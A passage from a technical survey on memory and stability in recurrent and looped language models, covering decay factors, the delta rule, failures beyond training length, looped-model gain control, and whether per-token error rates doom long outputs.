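where $M$ is the largest amount by which a single input can move the state. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a window of 66 inputs is enough for $\lambda = 0.9$, and 917 are enough for $\lambda = 0.99$. A feed-forward network, which has no loop, can read a window of that size and give nearly the same outputs. Miller and Hardt also proved that gradient descent finds nearly the same weights for both versions, provided the training steps shrink quickly enough.

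Miller and Hardt then forced networks to be stable during training. Basic recurrent networks performed about as well at predicting words, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 143.5 with the constraint and 146.7 without it. LSTMs did worse with the constraint, at 113.2 against 95.7. But when tested on real text, the unconstrained LSTMs also contracted over blocks of roughly 80 characters or 100 words. If a stable network performs as well as an unstable one, either the task does not need long memory or the unstable network does not have it. The networks and datasets were small, so the experiments are better evidence of how LSTMs of that period worked than of what recurrence can do.

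The theorem does not apply to the neuron that stores a bit, because that neuron does not meet Miller and Hardt's definition of stability. Its update brings states closer together near each attractor but pushes them apart between attractors. The neuron can keep its bit indefinitely, so a model that sees only a fixed window of recent inputs could not replace it.

### Sensitivity without exploding gradients

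A gain just below 1 might look like a safe compromise, since it gives long memory without explosion. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that such networks remain hard to train because small changes in the weights have large effects. A weight acts at every step, and a network with a longer memory retains the effects of more steps. For the one-number loop $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$, with independent random inputs of variance 1, they derive

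$$\mathbb{E}[h_t^2] = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

When $\lambda$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the typical size of the state grows from 2.3 to 22, but its typical sensitivity to $\lambda$ grows from 16 to about 15,800. This happens even though all these loops are contractions. Orthogonal weights prevent exploding gradients in the linear part but do not remove this sensitivity.

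Two changes help. The designer can scale the inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which keeps the state at a constant size, and train a number $\nu$ in place of $\lambda$, with $\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$. A given change in $\nu$ then moves $\lambda$ less as $\lambda$ approaches 1. With both changes, the typical sensitivity to $\nu$ is about 0.7 at both $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.999$. The correction is only partial when successive inputs resemble each other, as they do in most real data.

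It also helps if each number in the state has its own decay factor and does not mix with the others. This concentrates the sensitivity in a few weights. Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each weight, can then take smaller steps for those. In one test, a network with this structure and both changes clearly outperformed a fully connected linear one with ten times as many parameters.

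### Decay and the delta rule in current layers

Many current recurrent layers drop tanh from the state update and use $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ can depend on the current token. This update is linear in the state, so training can process many time steps in parallel, which a tanh update prevents.

Mamba-2, a widely studied state-space layer, uses a decay factor that cannot reach 1. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, the update is

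$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp(-\Delta_t e^{A}),$$

where $A$ is a learned number and the layer computes $\Delta_t$, which is always positive, from the current token. The exponent is therefore always negative, and $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 for any weights that training might find. With $A = 0$, a token that produces $\Delta_t = 0.01$ leaves 99% of the old state and writes little. A token that produces $\Delta_t = 2$ leaves 14% and writes strongly. The layer can thus learn to clear its state at the start of a new topic, but a single factor fades everything in that part of the state at once.

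Linear attention stores associations in a matrix $S$. For each token it computes a key $k_t$, which serves as an address, and a value $v_t$, and adds their product to the matrix: $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$. It reads a value back by multiplying $S$ by the key. Old values are never removed, so if a layer has stored 300 under the key for `connect_timeout` and later stores the correct value of 30 under the same key, reading that key returns 330 (for keys of length 1).

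The delta rule writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, the layer returns 30. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it returns 165, halfway between the old and new values. The update has a gain of $1-\beta_t$ in the direction of the key and a gain of 1 in all perpendicular directions, so it can correct one association without changing unrelated ones. Gated versions also add a decay factor.

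Correcting one value leaves the others unchanged only if their keys are perpendicular to its key. Suppose `read_timeout` has the correct value of 300, and its key overlaps with the key for `connect_timeout` by 0.2. Correcting the connection timeout from 300 to 30 then also changes the read timeout, to 246. The number of mutually perpendicular keys can't exceed the number of dimensions in each key, so some interference is unavoidable in a long text. The delta rule also can't correct a misreading unless the right value appears again later.

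### Failure beyond the training length

Many of these layers get much worse on texts longer than those in training, even though one would expect their bounded state and fading memory to let them handle any length. Chen and colleagues asked Mamba-2 models to find a five-digit number in a long text. Nearly all found it almost every time within 8,000 tokens, the training length, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the number had appeared very recently.

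Chen and colleagues attribute this to an overfull state. Some parts of the model still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. During training, the state had enough room for the whole text, so the model could perform well without learning to forget. On longer texts, old content interfered with new content. Multiplying the decay factors by 0.9999 and weakening new writes by a quarter reduced the problem without retraining, but worsened performance on short texts. Models learned to forget when trained on long enough texts, and the length required grew in proportion to the size of the state.

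Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose that beyond the training length, a model reaches states it never learned to use. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, the training length. They trained models for 500 more steps, about 0.1% of the original training, starting each text from the final state of an unrelated one. Models originally trained on 2,000-token sequences could then handle 128,000 tokens. The retrained models had larger states at almost every position, so large states were not themselves the problem.

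An overfull state is usually unfamiliar too, so the two explanations overlap, but they differ on the role of state size. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), training sequence length largely determined how long a sequence Mamba could handle, while state size had no observable effect. This counts against overfull states as a general explanation, though reconstructing images may fill a state differently from reading text.

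*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) shows that Mamba-3 also degrades beyond its training length and identifies another possible cause. Kamber and Parhi studied a one-layer linear network large enough to store its whole training context. Many different settings of its weights fit the training sequences equally well but behaved very differently on longer ones. Once the training steps were large enough to make training oscillate, still larger steps led to weights with a larger spectral radius and worse results on long sequences. The training length therefore does not determine the outcome by itself. It is not yet known whether the same mechanism operates in full language models. In practice, the repair by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu matters most, because it takes little compute and works on several types of layer. It shows that training on later states is enough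 to fix the failure, but not that the lack of such training was the only cause.

### Keeping track of a state that must not fade

Fading suits information that becomes less relevant with age, but not the position of a light switch, which after a thousand presses depends on every one of them. Tracking the switch is the parity task. An eigenvalue of −1 flips the sign of a stored value and preserves its size, while a decay factor between 0 and 1 can do neither. The delta rule can produce this eigenvalue, given by $1-\beta_t$, if $\beta_t$ is allowed to reach 2. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) introduced this extension, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that it lets a layer swap two states back and forth. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), layers with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 learned to track variables through records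 of running Python code, while transformers failed.

An eigenvalue of size 1 also preserves errors. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a linear layer that tracks states exactly cannot correct them. Take a series of inputs that restores the original situation, such as two presses of the switch. For a given series, the layer's combined update has the form $F(h) = Ah + b$. It must return the hidden state for "on", $c_1$, to itself, and likewise the one for "off", $c_2$. Subtracting the two conditions gives

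$$A(c_1 - c_2) = c_1 - c_2.$$

The gain in the direction that separates "on" from "off" is therefore exactly 1, so any error in that direction persists unchanged. A linear layer has the same gain in every state. The 1994 neuron avoids this problem because the slope of tanh varies with the state, which makes the gain less than 1 near each attractor and greater than 1 between them.

New errors then accumulate until the network confuses one state with another. Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest tested length at which the best version of each model was still at least 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. The harder task is to track the order of three objects as they are repeatedly rearranged.

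| Model | Parity | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Mamba | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule) | 1,000 / 1,000 | failed / 200 |
| Linear network with input-dependent gates | 1,000 / 700 | 500 / 1,000 |

Parity is an easy test, because each press reverses the sign of an old error without enlarging it. On the harder task, the linear models typically failed when the spread among hidden states that should have been equal reached the smallest gap between states that should have differed. The time at which the spread reached half that gap predicted when a model would fail, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The last row shows that a linear model can still work on sequences far longer than those it was trained on if it adds little error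 per step.

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, traced much of the new error in one family of linear models to a single term. These models update their state with reflections, which preserve the state's length, and then add a vector that depends on the input. Howe trained them to follow one of five objects through 32 rearrangements. After 512 rearrangements, their accuracy was 20%, no better than guessing, but without the added vector it was 100%. Even when Howe started training from a perfect solution with the vector set to zero, the vector grew and accuracy fell to 23%. Across four tasks, setting the vector to zero after training restored accurate tracking in 18 of 20 models. A loop with a gain of 1 can therefore run for a long time if almost no new error enters it. But on a fifth task, counting in threes, most models drifted even without the vector. A language model also could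 not just drop this term, because it carries the content of the text.

Tracking a program's state is also harder when the next state is uncertain, because the tracker has to update the probability of every possible state and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling is nonlinear, so a linear layer can't do it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* constructs sequences on which, without rescaling, a linear layer's state shrinks exponentially until the computer's limited precision loses the information.

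Developers of large models currently combine linear recurrent layers with attention, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro and the earlier Kimi Linear, which mixed attention with a delta-rule layer. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, such mixtures are useful because recurrent layers can track state in ways that transformers cannot, but their bounded state limits how many exact details they can recall. Attention can look up a lost timeout, but it helps less when the recurrent state has lost track after hundreds of changes, because the text may contain every change without stating the result. Chung and colleagues suggest adding nonlinear recurrent layers, which can correct such errors but lack the exact parallel computation that makes linear layers fast to train.

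## Passing a state through the same layers repeatedly

The recurrent layers described so far update their state once per token. A looped model sends each token's state through the same layers several times before it answers. The input stays the same from pass to pass, so the loop can settle at a fixed point. An engineer can change the number of passes after training, but extra passes help only if they lead to a state that gives a better answer.

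### The three parts of a looped model

Most looped language models have opening layers $P$, a repeated block $R$ and closing layers $C$. The opening layers turn the tokens $s$ into vectors $e$, the block updates the hidden state $h$, and the closing layers turn the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

$$e = P(s), \qquad h_{t+1} = R(h_t, e), \qquad p = C(h_T).$$

Every pass uses the same weights, so running four layers eight times takes as much computation as running 32 layers once, but only four layers' weights have to be stored. Running more passes at a hard point in a text also lets the model work longer without writing its intermediate steps as tokens. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every pass delays the next token, and that standard software stores separate attention data for each pass, so the memory needed for this data grows with the number of passes.

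*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800 billion tokens. Its results on reasoning benchmarks improved with more passes, up to a computing load equivalent to a 50-billion-parameter model's. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra passes did not make Huginn as accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as writing out its steps did. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and make four passes, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Ouro has no opening layers, and its repeated block receives the input only at the start, whereas Huginn's receives it on every pass.

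An older idea is to skip the passes and compute their end point. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) proposed using a root-finding program to solve $h^* = R(h^*, e)$ directly. Training then doesn't need to store the steps that led to the solution. A small change $d\theta$ in the weights moves the fixed point by $dh^*$, and both sides of the equation must change equally, so

$$dh^* = J\,dh^* + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\,d\theta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad dh^* = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\,d\theta,$$

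where $J$ is the Jacobian of the block at the fixed point. Memory use therefore stays constant however long the solver runs. The solver can still be slow, because the number of steps depends on how strongly the block contracts and, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes, on how difficult the input is. On image tasks, *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that simply repeating the layers could be both cheaper and more accurate.

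### Why each pass needs the input again

If a block is contractive and receives the input only through its starting state, repeated passes erase the input's influence. For example, the loop $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t$ converges to 0 from any starting state. Adding an encoding $e$ of the input at every pass gives $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + e$, which converges to $2e$ and so still depends on the input.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) extends this point to nonlinear networks. A looped network that does not receive its original input again has only isolated fixed points for almost all settings of its weights. The input can determine which fixed point the network reaches, by placing the initial state in that point's basin, but it cannot move the fixed points. It is also hard to train the network to reach the right one, because the gradient vanishes near an attracting fixed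 point, as it does in recurrent networks. Labovich trained small models to compute running sums on sequences of 32 bits and tested them on sequences of 512. Every version that did not receive the input again scored zero.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 12-layer models with random weights. None of the designs settled without the input, but most settled when the block received it on every pass. The exception was Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size.

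### How Parcae limits the gain

Training a looped model often fails because the state grows from pass to pass until the loss jumps or the run diverges. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain this by splitting the update into

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + N(h_t, e).$$

The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old state carries over directly, $B$ sets how the input enters, and $N$ contains attention and the other nonlinear operations. A transformer can be written this way because its layers have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Without $N$, the state after $t$ passes is

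$$h_t = A^t h_0 + (I + A + \dots + A^{t-1})\,B e.$$

If the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches $(I-A)^{-1}Be$, a fixed point that depends on the input. If $A$ is the identity matrix, each pass adds $Be$ to the state. If the spectral radius is above 1, the state can grow exponentially.

Some earlier models add the input to the state, which makes $A$ the identity. Huginn joins the two into one long vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix, so $A$ is whatever training makes of half that matrix. In Parcae, $A$ is diagonal, and its entries are

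$$a_i = \exp(-\Delta_i\, e^{\alpha_i}), \qquad \Delta_i > 0,$$

where training sets the numbers $\Delta_i$ and $\alpha_i$. This is the form of Mamba-2's decay factor, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. The entries of a diagonal matrix are its eigenvalues, so the spectral radius always stays below 1. A diagonal matrix also treats each number in the state separately, which rules out the temporary growth that non-normal matrices can produce.

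Prairie and colleagues compared designs at five learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. The baseline converged only at the lowest rate, 0.0002. With normalisation added to the path that carries the state, it also converged at 0.0004, and Parcae converged at every rate up to 0.001. The baseline runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the successful ones stayed below 1. This pattern alone could mean that divergence raised the spectral radius. Better evidence that $A$ was the cause comes from a separate test, in which a 140-million-parameter looped model that had diverged trained successfully once $A$ was constrained.

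The constraint covers only part of the update. The gain for a small error depends on $A$ plus the Jacobian of $N$, so if $A$ contributes 0.9 and $N$ contributes 0.3 in some direction, an error in that direction is multiplied by 1.2 in one pass. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same matrix in *Looped World Models* to predict how environments change, and argue that it keeps the state bounded over any length of rollout. This also requires the output of $N$ to be bounded, which normalising the input to each operation can ensure. Even then, two states within the bounds can move apart, so a bounded loop can still amplify errors.

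At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of benchmarks, while an ordinary transformer with equal parameters and training data scored 25.5. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1. These comparisons give looping an advantage, because Parcae repeats the middle third of its layers eight times and so applies about 3.3 times as many layers to each token. When 140-million-parameter models were compared at equal training compute, the result depended on the compute budget. The version without repeated passes did slightly better at the smallest budget, scoring 7.9 against 7.6, but looping did better at a budget 64 times larger, scoring 16.2 against 15.0.

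### Running more passes than in training

An ideal looped model would keep improving when it runs for longer than it did in training. Parcae's improvement levels off at about the average number of training passes, $\mu$. Prairie and colleagues fitted its loss after $T$ passes with

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z\,e^{-zT/\mu},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss the model approaches, and $Z$ and $z$ are constants. Because $T$ is divided by $\mu$, a model trained with twice as many passes needs twice as many to get equally close to its limit. Training seems to spread the work over the passes available, leaving little for later ones to do.

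*ARLoop* (2026) describes a similar ceiling in a model trained with at most four passes. Its design has separate parameters for each pass, so the researchers trained new ones for passes five to eight on another 500 million tokens. Perplexity still did not improve beyond the fourth pass. Training with more passes from the beginning can work better. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), the model with 12 passes had the best average score, although the gains shrank as passes increased. Neither feeding in the input again nor scaling down each layer's contribution was enough to make such deep loops work, and the full recipe combined several such measures.

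Looped models can extrapolate further on tasks with a clear step-by-step method, but the results vary. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some looped models could add binary numbers much longer than those in training, while others of the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer. The standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was 0.087 or 0.122, depending on how the researchers set the number of passes, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a model that works out which points in a graph are connected, and finds that extra passes help only within a finite window.

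Blayney and colleagues ran four language models for 128 passes on 256 mathematics problems to see which would settle. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model quickly approached fixed points for most tokens. Each layer in the repeated block had its own fixed point, so the state still changed from layer to layer but followed the same cycle on every pass. Ouro kept drifting, and at depths not used in training, its layers' attention over the text also moved away from the trained pattern.

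The spectral radius of $A$ was 0.48 in the converted Llama and about 0.5 in two other converted models, so training without Parcae's constraint does not always push it above 1. The radius was 0.24 in Huginn, but Blayney and colleagues caution that the linear analysis does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the state itself. They also trained small Parcae-style models with a single number in place of $A$. When that number was 0.25, perplexity remained steady far beyond the 16-pass training maximum, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose.

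Accuracy can fall sharply when an unstable model runs for too long. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B on five sets of mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned it, once in the ordinary way and once with their own method, STARS. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
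|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS varies the number of passes during training and penalises a large spectral radius in the Jacobian of the whole block, including its nonlinear part. Computing that radius exactly would take too much computation, so the program applies the Jacobian once to a random vector to estimate the most stretched direction, then penalises the stretch along it. On four-digit addition, a small model trained this way stayed at 100% accuracy however many passes it made. The penalty only slowed the decline in Ouro, which still lost almost nine points between four and eight passes.

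The same researchers found that the position of the normalisation step mattered more than its type. Normalising only the input to each operation let the state grow through the residual path, and accuracy held for a while before it collapsed. Normalising the state after each addition kept it bounded, but it settled where the answers were wrong, much as the Sudoku model settled on wrong grids.

### Growth of the state or a mismatch with training

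In several accounts, growth of the state causes these failures. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) explains why training may not prevent this growth. Many models normalise the state just before they read a prediction from it. Doubling the state's size then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the loss from that prediction does not penalise a larger state. The residual connections still carry the larger state into the next pass.

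Looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters were trained with four passes, no normalisation between passes, and a loss after every pass. The average length of the final state vector reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. Adding a small penalty on the state's size reduced these lengths to 17 and 22.

The predictions did not get much worse as the state grew. The normalised output uses only the state's direction. If a pass adds an update of roughly fixed size to a state of size $s$, that direction changes by an amount proportional to $1/s$, so the prediction barely changes when $s$ is very large. The smaller model with the large state had a perplexity of 5.58 after one pass and 5.59 after four, while the version with the penalty improved from 5.22 to 5.00. When the state is this large, the loop has a gain close to 1 for errors in direction, so extra passes do little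 to correct a mistake or make it worse.

In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (October 2026), Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues tested a different explanation. Ouro normalises its state at the end of every pass, using the same component that prepares the state for the output. The researchers switched off this normalisation between passes but kept it before the output. The change has no effect with a single pass, which they confirmed by checking that the results were identical.

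The altered model failed when given more passes. The task was to evaluate small logic circuits with a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The original Ouro-2.6B scored 0.642 at its trained depth of four passes and 0.583 at 32. The altered model scored 0.500 after two passes, 0.058 after three and zero after four. It could score below chance because its top choice was no longer either of the two allowed answers. Its probabilities had spread over almost the whole vocabulary, and by 32 passes it had settled mostly on one irrelevant token.

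Growth could not explain this collapse, since the state's length stayed within a factor of about 2 of its value after one pass. Viakhirev and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the loop the model was trained with and the one it was running, because its later layers had learned to process normalised states and now received a different kind. The problem was not confined to the output layer, since a simple classifier trained on the altered states also did little better than chance. The states no longer held the answer in a form that the classifier could extract.

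The researchers then trained models with 19 million parameters from scratch, 16 with normalisation between passes and 16 without. All of them made four passes in training. Their average accuracy on the circuits was:

| Passes in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation between passes | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.932 |
| With normalisation between passes | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.772 | 0.618 | 0.584 |

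Removing normalisation from a trained model ruined its performance, but models trained without normalisation did better at every depth than those trained with it. They also did better on a second task, following pointers through a list, but the difference was smaller, and at 32 passes it could have been due to chance.

A mismatch explains the broken Ouro model but not this table, where every model ran with the loop it had learned. Growth of the state may explain the table by stabilising the loop, the opposite of its usually expected effect. States grew 4.8-fold in the models without normalisation and 1.45-fold in the others. As a state grows, each pass changes its direction less, so the loop may settle before the state drifts away from a good answer. Normalisation restores each update's full size relative to the state. Viakhirev and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure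 the updates. It fits Sharma and Vu's calculation for models whose states had grown so much that extra passes no longer had any effect.

The growth and mismatch diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, because either fault can occur without the other. Prairie and colleagues studied training runs that diverged, where a spectral radius above 1 can make the state grow on every pass. The October experiment altered a trained model whose state stayed at an ordinary size.

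Results conflict on moderate growth beyond the trained depth. It came with worse predictions in the experiment by Blayney and colleagues, but with better extrapolation in the small circuit models. Blayney's models predicted ordinary text and were trained with a varying number of passes, while the circuit models gave one-token answers and were always trained with four, so nobody yet knows which difference matters. The effect of normalisation is also disputed. Labovich found that it made small models more reliable when they also received the input on every pass.

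The mismatch is the more immediate risk for anyone who modifies a looped model. Removing normalisation from the small models trained with it reduced their accuracy. Retraining only the output layers recovered about a third of the loss, and ten times as much retraining barely helped. Retraining the last layer of the repeated block as well recovered all of the loss on the circuits.

The October study also shows that comparing models after the same number of passes can exaggerate the benefit of looping. It compared a six-layer model trained with four passes to an ordinary 24-layer transformer, so both applied 24 layers in training. After 32 passes on the circuits, the looped model scored 0.907 and the ordinary transformer 0.490. But 32 passes is eight times the looped model's trained depth and 32 times the ordinary transformer's. When both ran at eight times their trained depth, the scores were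 0.907 and 0.828, a difference too small to be reliable with six training runs each.

### What Attractor Models change

Attractor Models return to the idea of solving for the fixed point, but give the solver a better start. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, first run an ordinary transformer to produce a proposed output vector $y_0$. A second, usually smaller network $F$ then refines it by

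$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, y_0)$$

until the change falls below a chosen tolerance or the solver reaches a maximum number of steps. The solver combines several recent steps to converge faster than plain repetition. Every intermediate $y_t$ is already a possible output, so the model can make a prediction from it at any time.

The starting point strongly affects both perplexity and convergence. In models of 60 million parameters, starting from the proposal gave a perplexity of 34.1, and 99.7% of tokens converged. Starting from zeros gave a perplexity of 43.9, and 71.3% converged. When the network received the proposal only at the start rather than at every step, 12.4% of tokens converged, which is consistent with Labovich's argument that a loop needs its input throughout.

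At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model scored 26.8 on Core, compared with 25.1 for Parcae. Across the three sizes tested, it also used 25–31% less training compute. Its memory use in training stayed almost constant as the number of steps rose, while Parcae's grew.

After training, the refinement was almost unnecessary because the first transformer had learned to place its proposal close to the fixed point. Without running the solver, the model matched or beat Parcae run with eight passes. For language modelling, the loop therefore served mainly to train a better ordinary network. This removes most of the risk of running too many passes, but also the hope that a model could solve harder problems by running for longer.

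Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that their training method also discourages unstable loops, because the factor $(I-J)^{-1}$ in the exact gradient becomes very large as the loop approaches instability. But they train their language models with an approximation that takes less compute and omits this factor, so the argument does not directly explain why those models converge.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 55% on very difficult Sudokus, and an Attractor Model of the same size (27 million parameters) scored 91.4% on the same puzzles. An Attractor Model with 7 million parameters scored 54.3%, while a rival looped model of that size scored 74.7%. The solver stops when the state reaches a fixed point and no longer changes, which can happen on a wrong grid as well as a correct one.

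## Does a small error rate per step doom long outputs?

A language model takes each token it writes back in as input, so an early error stays in the context for every later token. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this makes long answers almost certain to go wrong, however small the chance of an error in any one token. His algebra is correct, but there is dispute about what counts as an error and whether its probability stays the same as the text grows.

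### LeCun's premises and the horizon formula

LeCun (2024) put the argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard. It rests on four premises:

1. Every token has the same probability of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. Errors at different tokens are independent.
3. Nothing that comes later repairs an error.
4. A single error makes the whole answer wrong.

If $p$ now stands for the probability that a step is correct, the probability that all $n$ steps are correct is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest output that meets the requirement:

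$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Correct per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem, but under the same formula, small gains in accuracy allow much longer outputs. When $p$ is close to 1, an output has an even chance of avoiding a fatal error at a length of about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 would look like a minor improvement on a test of single steps, but it extends the length from 69 steps to 138. A coding session of 100,000 tokens would have even odds if the agent averaged one fatal error in about 144,000 tokens. That rate is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

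### Which premises the conclusion needs

LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and it is an obvious target for critics. The conclusion survives without it, however. Let the hazard $h_t$ be the chance that step $t$ is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. Then

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n),$$

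whether or not errors are independent. Success falls at least exponentially if the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level. If instead the hazard falls as $0.1/t$, making a long output ten times longer multiplies success by only about 0.8. If it falls as $0.1/t^2$, success levels off above zero. LeCun's argument therefore depends much more on the fixed error rate than on independence.

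Dependence between errors does matter when someone estimates the hazard from an average error rate. If 1% of tokens are wrong but errors come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in 1,000 tokens. The chance that the text contains an error then reaches 50% at nearly 700 tokens, rather than at 69 as it would if errors were independent.

The third and fourth premises are partly a matter of definition. On LeCun's slide, an error is a token that takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If a model writes "the connection timeout is 300 seconds", checks the file and then corrects itself, most readers would accept the finished answer, so the wrong number was not an error in this sense. This definition makes both premises true, but the error rate in the formula must then count only slips that spoil the finished answer. That rate may be far lower than the ordinary rate of slips.

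If every slip counts as an error, the model must include recovery, as the two-state chain described earlier does. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes fitting both this chain and LeCun's formula to success rates at different output lengths, in systems with a strict checker, such as the proof language Lean. The post reports no results, so it does not settle the question.

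A checker can greatly increase how long an output can run without an error, but only if retries have a real chance of succeeding. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, and a checker catches every wrong step and allows up to three attempts. If the attempts fail independently, one step in a million fails all three, and the length at which an output has even odds of being error-free rises from 69 steps to about 693,000. If half of the failures come from a gap in the model's knowledge and recur on every attempt, one step in 200 still fails, and that length only doubles to 138 steps.

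A model's wrong answers sometimes vary between attempts and sometimes repeat. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which taking the majority answer from several attempts raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Many of the wrong attempts must therefore have gone wrong in different ways. Voting does little for questions of fact, because a model that lacks the fact tends to give the same wrong answer each time. Feedback through text doesn't always help either, because errors left in the context can make later errors more likely.

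### How far a few key tokens carry the risk

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the premise that all tokens have the same error rate. Most tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, follow from the words around them. A few depend on distant context or commit the text to something, and Arbuzov and colleagues call these key tokens. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

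where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the much lower rate on the others. They argue that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context builds up, and that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. Success could then decline far more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, or even stop declining.

The difference in speed depends almost entirely on $k$. The next table uses an assumed error rate of 1% for key tokens and 0% for the rest.

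| Number of key tokens | Length at even odds |
|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | about 770 tokens |
| Square root of the length | about 4,800 tokens |
| Natural logarithm of the length | about $10^{30}$ tokens |
| Never more than 50 | none, since success stays at about 60% |

The 9% figure comes from measurements of natural text, where about that share of tokens depended substantially on distant context. A model's perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with its performance on long-context tasks, while its perplexity on the other tokens did not predict that performance. This is good evidence that average accuracy per token is a poor guide to reliability.

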